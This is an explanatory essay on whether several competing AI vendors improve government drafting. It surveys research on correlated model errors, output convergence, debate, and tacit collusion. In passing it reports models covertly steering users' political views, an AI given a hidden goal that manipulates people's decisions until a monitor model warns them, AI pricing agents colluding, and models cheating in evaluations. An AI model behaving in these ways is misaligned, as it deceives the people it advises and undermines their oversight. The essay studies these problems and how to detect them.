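The models pushed their own side least on policy, and more than four times as hard on moral questions. Across all topics, replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46 percent of the time when the user disagreed with the model's side, and 16 percent when the user agreed with it. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed one in 42 percent of its critical replies, and no other model did so in more than 9 percent.

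Conversations with AI can change people's political views. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans who discussed a political topic with a biased model moved toward its stance, even when they had initially opposed it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that a conversation with a randomly chosen layperson moved people's views on UK policy by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with an AI persuader moved them by 8.2 points more than that.

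Pradhan and colleagues didn't test whether a second adviser would expose the steering, but their results suggest that it depends on the pair. The positions differ between vendors, so two models that push opposite sides would at least show the official that the question is contested, while two that push the same side would seem to confirm each other. If an official already favours a policy, Ministral and Qwen will probably both agree with them.

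An agency can avoid this by assigning the sides. When Pradhan and colleagues asked for the best argument for a stated position, all six models argued either side at almost full strength and showed hardly any slant of their own. This suggests that a model's slant matters most where the official's instructions leave something open. Agencies can also easily test for steering by asking a model the same question twice, with opposite leanings, and checking whether both replies favor the same side.

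### When rival arguments help the judge

AI safety researchers have studied assigned sides under the name *debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

The results in *Moloch's Bargain* contrast with those of an important early study by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' results further, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Persuasiveness is presumably less dangerous when an equally persuasive opponent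 can answer. Other researchers found that when debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Two newer studies tested people who started with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across a set of experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Both studies gave participants two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

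| Study | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the single adviser was wrong half the time by design, more often than most real advisers are, but the comparison with debate is still useful. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6 percent of debates. Debate's advantage was smaller among sceptics and not statistically significant. In Carro and colleagues' study, the debate group started lower than the other group, which may explain part of its larger gain, and its final score was still not far above guessing.

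These results support having drafts compete, but they provide little evidence about having several vendors. In both studies, the two debaters were copies of one model, GPT-4o in the first and Claude Opus 4.5 in the second. The researchers created the disagreement by assigning the sides, and exactly one debater always had the right answer. Two drafts of a regulation can both be wrong, or both leave out the same group of people, and then no debate between them will start. Different drafters are valuable mainly if each raises points that the other would never have thought to dispute.

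A second system can also act as a critic instead of writing a rival draft. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions about hiring, file access, business strategy and investment with help from an AI. In some conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate, and it succeeded 65.4 percent of the time. When another model watched the conversation and privately warned the person of manipulation, the AI's success rate fell to 30.4 percent. The warnings also made people too cautious, and those with honest assistants reached the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often.

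The warning model was an older, weaker model from the same family as the one it monitored. This is encouraging for agencies that can't afford two top models. However, the manipulative AI was following explicit instructions, and a slant from training may be harder to detect.

### The cost of comparing

Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes to judge a single claim. At that rate, judging the facts behind a regulation that rests on 100 disputed ones would take more than 18 hours, whereas the Department of Transportation's general counsel wanted a whole draft in 20 minutes. Comparing drafts could therefore use up much of the time that AI saves in writing them.

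More advisers don't necessarily help. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. They got advice from one, three or five simple prediction models, each correct 70 percent of the time. With three advisers instead of one, people's accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on income and from about 64 to 68 percent on dating, but didn't improve significantly on reoffending. Five advisers were no better than three, and when the five split three to two, their advice didn't improve people's answers.

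For a buyer of AI drafts, the most useful result is that one dissenting adviser helped people keep correct answers. In the income task, participants whose first answer was correct stuck to it 21 percent of the time when all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, and 60 percent of the time when one of the three dissented. The other tasks showed the same pattern. But dissent also made people less willing to abandon a wrong answer when the majority was right. The advisers were also far simpler than language models.

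The order in which drafts are read can also matter. Carro and colleagues had both debaters argue at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges could favour whoever spoke second. They also swapped the order of the arguments between debates. An agency that always opens the incumbent vendor's draft first could unintentionally give one side an advantage.

*Staged comparison* could reduce the workload and these biases. Officials would first write down what the rule should achieve and which facts would change their minds. They would then see two drafts in random order, with the disagreements marked, and focus on those. They would need a third draft only where a disagreement is both important and hard to settle. For major decisions, several officials could judge separately and vote. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into panels and weighted the votes by confidence,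 accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, and discussion among panel members did not improve it further.

None of these experiments tested the whole procedure on long documents. Its obvious weakness is that officials who look only where the drafts differ will miss any errors the drafts share.

### Who compares the drafts for the chooser?

A busy official may instead ask another AI to read the drafts and recommend one, which can undo what competition achieved. Suppose again that the drafters are at 10 and 0 on the line, the chooser is at 5 and the fallback is at 2. When the drafters competed for the chooser's approval, both drafts moved to 5. If the AI ranking the drafts leans toward 6 and passes on only the one it prefers, both drafts will move to 6, because the drafters now need the ranker's approval.

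If the ranker favors 9 and takes into account that the chooser will reject anything above 8, the drafter at 10 can offer 8. The drafter at 0 can't offer anything that the chooser would accept and the ranker would rank higher. The chooser gets 8, the same result as with the lone drafter, even though two opposed systems took part.

A summariser has similar power even if it shows every draft, because it decides what the official learns about each. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of news interviews and product reviews with the originals. Most of the models changed the framing, for example from neutral to negative, in about 15 percent of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. Those models are old, and current ones may well do better. But if the agency relies on one summariser, any remaining slant would affect every comparison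 it makes. The summariser might also share the drafters' errors and so fail to mention them.

Tools that show people competing drafts can easily start choosing between them on the user's behalf. Tsuchiya and Baba describe TeamAI, a service that sends the same prompt to several models and displays the answers side by side. *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that goes further. It predicts what kind of task the user has, selects which models to run first and can merge their answers into one text. Passages from a single model appear in that model's colour, while passages on which the models agree are merged and left unmarked to signal consensus and reliability. An error that all the models share would therefore look like the most trustworthy part of the answer. In a study with 18 people, the system took less time and mental effort than switching between browser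 tabs and left users more satisfied, but these measures don't show whether they ended up with better text.

Many people already use more than one assistant. In a survey of 383 mostly young people, Shi and colleagues found that 93 percent used at least two, and the 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) averaged 2.83 platforms. They may not compare answers to the same question, however. Shi and colleagues also gave 19 people a site with four models for a week, and these participants consulted an average of 3.26 models per request. But the researchers required at least 70 requests from each person and paid more for more data, so people probably consult fewer models per request in ordinary use.

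In interviews, these users said they were more inclined to adopt an answer that raised a point they hadn't expected, because it made the model seem more thorough. This habit is reasonable when the extra point is relevant, but a vendor could easily exploit it by adding impressive detail.

The best protection is for the official to keep the power to amend. In the earlier example, a chooser who could write a draft with modest effort refused anything beyond 6. The same limit applies to a ranker, so one that leans toward 9 could get only 6. Two full drafts should also make amending easier, since the official can take a missing clause from the losing draft. Many of Shi and colleagues' users combined answers this way. This works only if the original drafts remain available and someone reads at least some of them, so an agency might use a summariser to find disagreements but not to settle them.

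### Could the drafters collude?

Vendors that meet in one contest after another might learn to compete less hard without agreeing to. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and the evidence about AI comes from pricing. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, and Fish and colleagues (2026) extended such experiments to language models.

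*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested sellers that use different models. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, using the cheapest models from four providers. When all four used Claude or all four used Gemini, they captured 72 to 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist. When all four used DeepSeek, they captured 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge.

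Mixing providers didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they combined, while those that included Claude were less so. Only the market with all four providers was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. An agency therefore can't assume that AI systems will compete hard just because they come from different vendors.

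How much of this applies to drafting depends on what the drafters want. All sellers gain from a higher price, but two drafters whose ideals are 10 and 0 can't both gain on a single rule, since any move away from 5 brings the rule closer to one ideal and further from the other. Taking turns, with a rule at 8 one year and 2 the next, gains them nothing on average either. To gain from colluding, they need something to trade, such as two rules that matter to them to different degrees. Drafters at 10 and 9 don't need to collude, because they already want nearly the same thing.

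Vendors that care only about winning contracts are closer to Lee's sellers. They could all save money by doing little to check facts or consult affected groups, as long as none of them raises the standard.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also explains that tacit collusion can last only if the parties value future profits enough to resist a quick gain today. Sellers can see at once when a rival cuts its price, but a vendor may struggle to tell whether a rival's 200-page draft is unusually good or merely different. This makes collusion on quality harder to sustain than collusion on price, but also harder for the agency to detect.

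Letting drafters see and criticise each other's work helps expose omissions, but it also helps them learn each other's habits. An agency could keep that exchange and still disrupt collusion by changing which vendors compete with each other and occasionally asking an outsider for a draft. If the outsider's draft is clearly better than both regular ones, the regular vendors have probably stopped competing, whether or not they meant to.

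## How different are the drafts of today's AI models?

The value of a second AI drafter falls quickly as its errors become correlated with those of the first. Suppose that each of two drafters leaves out the option the chooser would have wanted in 30 percent of cases. How often both leave it out depends on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 when one drafter's misses don't predict the other's and 1 when the two always miss together. For two drafters with the same miss rate *p*,

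chance that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation between misses | Cases in which both miss | Share of the first drafter's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the official has to read a second draft every time, but that draft includes the option missing from the first in only about 4 cases out of 100. Two much worse drafters, each missing the option half the time, would do slightly better as a pair if their misses were independent, since both would miss it in 25 percent of cases.

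Adding more drafters may not help much either. Suppose all AI drafters succeed or fail together in 80 percent of cases and independently in the rest, which also gives a correlation of 0.8. They will then all miss the option in at least 24 percent of cases, however many the agency uses.

Researchers have mostly measured similarity on exam questions, one-word answers and short texts, which are easier to score than a bill or a regulation. Anyone estimating ρ for a bill or a regulation has to infer it from those easier tasks.

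### Shared mistakes on exam questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They looked only at these questions because good models agree whenever both are right. The results came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models, and a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, had 349.

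Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models that both answer wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the chance rate is about 13 percent and the average pair agreed 42 percent of the time.

Some pairs of models were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. An agency that bought both would have gotten nearly the same mistakes from two different vendors.

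They also estimated what makes a pair of models more alike. On HELM, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points, other things equal. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points. On Hugging Face, the same company added about 7 points, the same underlying architecture about 8, and higher accuracy in both models about 5. An agency that chooses the two best models on the market as its drafters may therefore be choosing two of the most alike.

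However, the 60 percent figure can't be used in the formula for ρ, because it describes only cases where both models have failed, while ρ depends on how often they fail together. Both measures matter to someone choosing between drafts, because two drafts with the same mistake seem to confirm each other.

A hiring simulation in the same paper is more relevant to the problem of missing options. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues then simulated firms with the same vacancy, each interviewing the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors the models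 shared. But the result shows how an option could be missing from all 20 drafts.

Correlated errors also affect an AI that ranks drafts for the official. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A ranker like this would tend to reject a draft for correcting an error that the ranker also makes.

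### Are the models alike, or are some questions just hard?

Any claim that AI models agree too much needs a *null model*, an assumption about how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to pick any wrong answer. But real questions often have one especially tempting wrong answer, and some questions are much harder than others.

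Differences in difficulty alone can make independent drafters look correlated. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and each drafter misses the right option in 5 percent of easy cases and 55 percent of hard ones, which still averages 30 percent. Within each half, the two drafters' misses are independent. But because most misses fall in the hard half, both drafters miss the option in about 15 percent of all cases, instead of the 9 percent expected if every case were equally difficult. Anyone who ignored difficulty would calculate a correlation of 0.3.

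Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with difficulty included. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

σ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy or hard the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether what remained was still correlated between models.

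The correlations became much weaker, and some turned from strongly positive to slightly negative. But a second experiment suggests that this is poor evidence that the models would produce independent drafts. When Jo and colleagues fitted the same null model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among them vanished, although these models probably have much of their design and training in common. It reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. This happens because the method counts a question as hard if every model in the sample fails it, and can reveal that those models are alike only if some other model gets the question right.

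They also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as expected agreement, because it can't be determined from the data. For HELM, Jo and colleagues couldn't say whether the models are independent or so similar that the method can't detect the similarity. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, they concluded that some real similarity remains. The models there form two clusters, which match who built the models more closely than which subjects they are good at.

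In the example with easy and hard cases, both drafters miss the option 15 percent of the time, whatever the cause. The dispute over the cause matters to a chooser mainly when picking a remedy. If some omissions are hard for anyone to spot, another vendor won't help much, and the agency would do better to give its drafters more evidence or ask a specialist. If they are hard only for models trained the way today's are, a differently trained drafter could catch them.

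### The same ideas in open-ended answers

A draft has many acceptable versions, so two models have much more room to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do differ. They took 100 real requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They compared the answers using software that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

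Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 80 percent in 79 percent of tests. Asking a second company's model seems to have changed the text only a little more than asking the first model again.

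Jiang and colleagues compared these percentages only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 10 to 20 percent. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. They reexamined responses from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs were typically 70 to 72 percent similar. Between 20 and 32 percent of them, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, passed the 80 percent mark that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

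So the lower end of the 71 to 82 percent range is about what you would expect from two models with different ideas. But some convergence remains under the stricter comparison. In the original study, pairs of answers by the same model to the same request passed 80 percent two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the original paper's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and seemed to produce only two, a river and a weaver. They found that the river dominated, but that the models also produced many less common metaphors. The river appeared in 90.2 percent of the original answers available to them and in 80.5 percent of the answers they collected from 15 newer models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be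 repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Researchers found that better instructions produced more variety, though mostly within each model. Telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised one measure of variety within a model by 66 percent, but variety between models rose by only 26 percent, and on another measure it didn't rise at all. An agency can probably get a wider range of drafts from one system by asking for it, but the same instruction is unlikely to make two systems much more different from each other.

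### One hundred and five models name a tree

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem of scoring similarity by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of all answers. The models chose "oak" as the tree 95 percent of the time, and "hammer" as the tool equally often. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" in 46 percent of cases. Answers from the 87 models made by major companies were at least as concentrated as those from the whole group, so small or obscure models weren't responsible.

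The less common answers were also alike. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91 percent of the time, and when it named an inventor other than Edison, it was Tesla 95 percent of the time. In a smaller test with 44 models, 78 percent of answers to a request for an unusual fruit were durian or rambutan. An official who rejects the obvious draft and asks several vendors for something different may therefore get the same second choice from all of them.

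Parikh also compared the models with people, using a survey in which American undergraduates listed members of a category. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's first answers, and models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. When asked for a fruit, 14 percent of people named an orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers did. The comparison is rough, because the students answered around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could. Counting each model once, as one would count a person, didn't eliminate the gap. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' answers were about as varied as an even split among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for people's answers.

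The census is best read as evidence of what models do by default. It doesn't show that they can't name other trees. A one-word prompt gives them no facts, whereas someone drafting a rail-safety rule has a file full of them, and those facts could lead two models to different proposals or to the same one.

Some models stood apart, though often in ways that wouldn't help someone choosing between drafts. Phi-4 was the most unusual. No other model gave 32 percent of its answers, but some of these were wrong, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. Several other unusual models gave more common answers when Parikh turned down the randomness in their output. A useful second drafter needs to differ consistently, as Claude Fable 5 did when it named mango as its fruit in all eight runs. Step-by-step reasoning also mattered, since 22 of the 25 models that let users turn it off gave more conventional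 answers with it on.

It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. Across six major providers, newer releases tended to give more conventional answers (correlation between release order and unusualness −0.27, *p* = 0.042). But that comparison mixes large models with small, fast ones. When Parikh compared flagships with flagships and small models with small models, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen did become more conventional. Some of the fifth-generation Claude models moved the other way, while others stayed close to the consensus. Leaving out Claude restores a significant trend, but Parikh chose that test after seeing the data. The census therefore doesn't show that all major models are converging, and an agency would have to check the systems it is considering.

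### The forecasting figure of 0.8

The 0.8 in the opening example is close to the highest correlation reported between models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 568 yes-or-no questions with already known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and put them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. He calculated each model's error as its predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and he concluded that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise added.

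That conclusion is too strong, because the method produces high correlations by itself. Each model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the questions turn out yes. Their forecasts are completely independent, but whenever the answer is yes both errors are negative, and whenever it is no both are positive. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

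(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Spiro contrasts his figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is meaningful only if the human figures come from the same calculation. (The résumé ratings in Kim and colleagues' paper have a milder version of this problem. They found correlations of around 0.65 after subtracting one human rating from every model's score, so any quirk in that rating affected all the models.)

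All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of shared bias. Averaging their forecasts would leave that bias in place. But GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and all three models were much less accurate than the Metaculus community, so even this bias may not hold for current systems. The 0.8 in the table is best treated as a pessimistic case.

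### Comments on real regulations

Public rulemaking provides evidence that is closer to drafting. In DOCKET, the comparison of AI feedback with human comments on proposed US rules, Spangher and colleagues found that models wrote in much the same style as human commenters but made different points. For GPT-5 mini, the contrast was large:

| Share of claims that | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
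| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The models also opposed a proposal outright in only about 5 percent of their claims, compared with 30 percent of human claims. Their comments covered 78 to 99 percent of the text's provisions, while people concentrated on fewer than half.

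Spangher and colleagues tested five models from two companies, OpenAI and Meta, and the tilt toward government commenters and away from labour unions appeared in both companies' models. Part of the reason seems to be subject matter. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. An official who asked both companies' models for comments on a rail rule might therefore hear a lot about procedure from each and little about the risks to track workers from either. (Human commenters agreed relatively little with unions too, but the models did so even less.)

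Asking a model to write as a union representative changed the position it took more than the arguments it used. Most models covered more of what people had said when they played seven such roles in turn. GPT-5's coverage of human claims rose from 38 to 60 percent, mainly because it produced several times as many claims. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from comments on other rules worked better than role-playing for accuracy, raising the share of its claims that matched a human one from 18 to 25 percent. If missing information is the main problem, giving one drafter the unions' evidence may help more than adding a second drafter without it.

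But DOCKET compares models with people, not with each other. If two models each matched a quarter of human claims, they could be matching the same quarter or different ones. The two companies' models have similar preferences, which suggests a good deal of overlap, but Spangher and colleagues didn't report how much.

### Models in a policy negotiation

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice of vendor affects policy. The researchers ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated citizens and divided a budget among four priorities, such as four ways of dealing with deepfakes. The agents ran on models from five companies. A separate model wrote the group's policy, and the researchers measured how close the final budget came to what each citizen had wanted.

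Citizens represented by Claude Opus 5 got closer to their preferred budget than those represented by any other model, and those represented by Mistral Large did worst. The other three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were statistically indistinguishable. When Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with five Gemini models, the best and worst differed by 1.28 percentage points, less than the gap between companies. Buying from different companies thus brought more variety than buying different models from one company, although three of the five companies' models performed about the same.

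The experiment measured how well an agent advances someone's wishes, not what it would write on its own. Two equally effective agents might draft very different rules. Changing the model that wrote the policy would have been a more revealing test, but Anthis and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash for that throughout.

Their other experiment gives an idea of what relying on one writer looks like. In 1,000 discussions, groups of agents agreed on rules for swarms of AI agents, and Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the text. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some actions. Only 35 protected agents from punishment for reporting a problem, and only 10 set a penalty for deliberately false reports or sabotage. The model could produce the rarer ideas, but an official would have to read about 29 such policies, on average, to find one that protects whistleblowers. If another company's model routinely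 included that protection, a single draft from it would be more useful on this point than dozens more from the first. If it also included the protection only 3 or 4 percent of the time, adding the second model would help very little here.

### Differences in conduct

Models that produce similar ideas can still behave differently. In policy-advice tests by Pradhan and colleagues, for instance, different vendors' models took different sides on contested questions and varied in how strongly they argued for them.

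UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examines whether AI models cheat in its tests. It counts a model as cheating when it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. An automated monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the results as minimum estimates.

Cheating would matter for drafting because a system that takes shortcuts on hard tasks might, for instance, report that it had checked a rule against existing law when it hadn't.

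But if one model cheats more than another, that is a reason to choose the more honest one, not to keep both. A second drafter is valuable if it has different strengths from the first, and a cheating rate doesn't measure that.

### What to measure in long drafts

It is still hard to measure how similar two long drafts are. Jo and colleagues say it remains unclear what a suitable null model for free text would be, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that no automatic measure of similar meaning has been properly tested against human judgment at the scale researchers now use. Comparing wording is not enough, because two 200-page rules could share most of their text but differ in the one exemption that matters, or share almost no sentences but leave out the same people.

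An agency needs to know how often both drafters miss something important, not how similar their drafts are in general. It can count these misses directly if it has a list of things a good draft should have included, which past rulemaking can supply. When an agency adds a provision after the public comment period, it in effect admits that its first draft left something out. DOCKET contains about 72,000 provisions that appear in final rules but not in the proposals. In a sample of public comments that Spangher and colleagues linked to such additions, the agency had taken wording directly from the comment 26 percent of the time.

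Researchers could give several companies' models the background material for those rules, without the comments, and ask each for a draft. Experts would then check which of the later additions each draft already included. The rules would have to be newer than the models' training data, so that no model had been trained on the final versions. A few hundred omissions, spread over many rules, should be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 9 percent from one of 15 or 26 percent.

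The test should also include a second draft from the same model, which is told to look for what its first draft left out. Parikh's census and the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues both suggest that a single system can produce some variety, and a second draft from the same vendor is much easier to get than a second vendor. If another company's draft catches 40 percent of the first draft's omissions and the same model's second draft catches 35 percent, the new vendor adds very little independence. If the second draft catches only 10 percent, the case for a new vendor is far stronger.

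## Why do separately built models become alike, and which differences in training last?

Two drafters may miss the same things because the task is hard for anyone, or because their developers train on much of the same text, buy similar example answers, compete on the same benchmarks and use each other's outputs. Software engineers studied mistakes caused by the task itself decades before today's language models existed.

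### Programs that separate teams wrote

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program. If three teams write a safety-critical program this way and the system follows the majority, one team's bug does no harm as long as no other team's program fails on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They noted that Swedish State Railways was already using two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed.

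Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, working alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on about 126 tests.

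About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

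Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had worked casually and tested too little. They said that in their own study, only one pair of identical faults had turned up among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this study had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Two different bugs can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics had taken part. Those programs were written by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and their failures weren't independent either. This is Knight and Leveson's own account of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss.

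The same reply reports that, on average, a single program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004 percent. Voting was much less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, but it still removed more than nine in ten failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding agents with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 times would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

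Using different vendors' agents helped only a little. Among programs that failed at least once, 65 percent of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different agents. But none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so adding Codex as a second vendor would have helped a lot. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

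The students in 1986 made the same mistakes even though they didn't share a training corpus as language models do. Some of the overlap between AI drafters must therefore come from the task, and training models differently won't remove that part.

### What base models already share

Developers start from much the same web text and use similar architectures, which makes their models alike, including internally. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary of features built for several language models at once, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept. The models activated matching features on similar passages (median correlation 0.72), even in text not used to build the dictionary. A feature for rock layers made Google's Gemma 3 more likely to produce the word "sedimentary" and Alibaba's Qwen3 more likely to produce its Chinese equivalent.

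Sharing concepts isn't a problem in itself, since any competent drafter of a rail rule needs the concept of a train. It would be a problem if models also shared a habit of reaching for the same few concepts first. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the origin of that habit. They took 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each from the same model, and measured how similar the answers were after each stage of post-training:

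| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3.1, 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after the first stage. This fits Olmo better than Tulu. Schaeffer and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which even answers with different ideas score about 0.7. By that standard, the Tulu models' answers may still have been quite varied until preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. But the set of requests that produced the most uniform answers was nearly the same after the first stage as at the end, which suggests that later stages mostly strengthened an existing pattern.

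Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates the pattern or reveals it by training the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, the five topics they later tested. The trained model still tended to use one particular comparison for most of these topics, such as a river for time. On average, the most common comparison made up 39 percent of answers.

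The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison's average share rose to 69 percent. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison's share reached only 1 to 12 percent. When it used food ("time is a sandwich"), the model never adopted the comparison, and the one it had originally made most often usually remained the most common.

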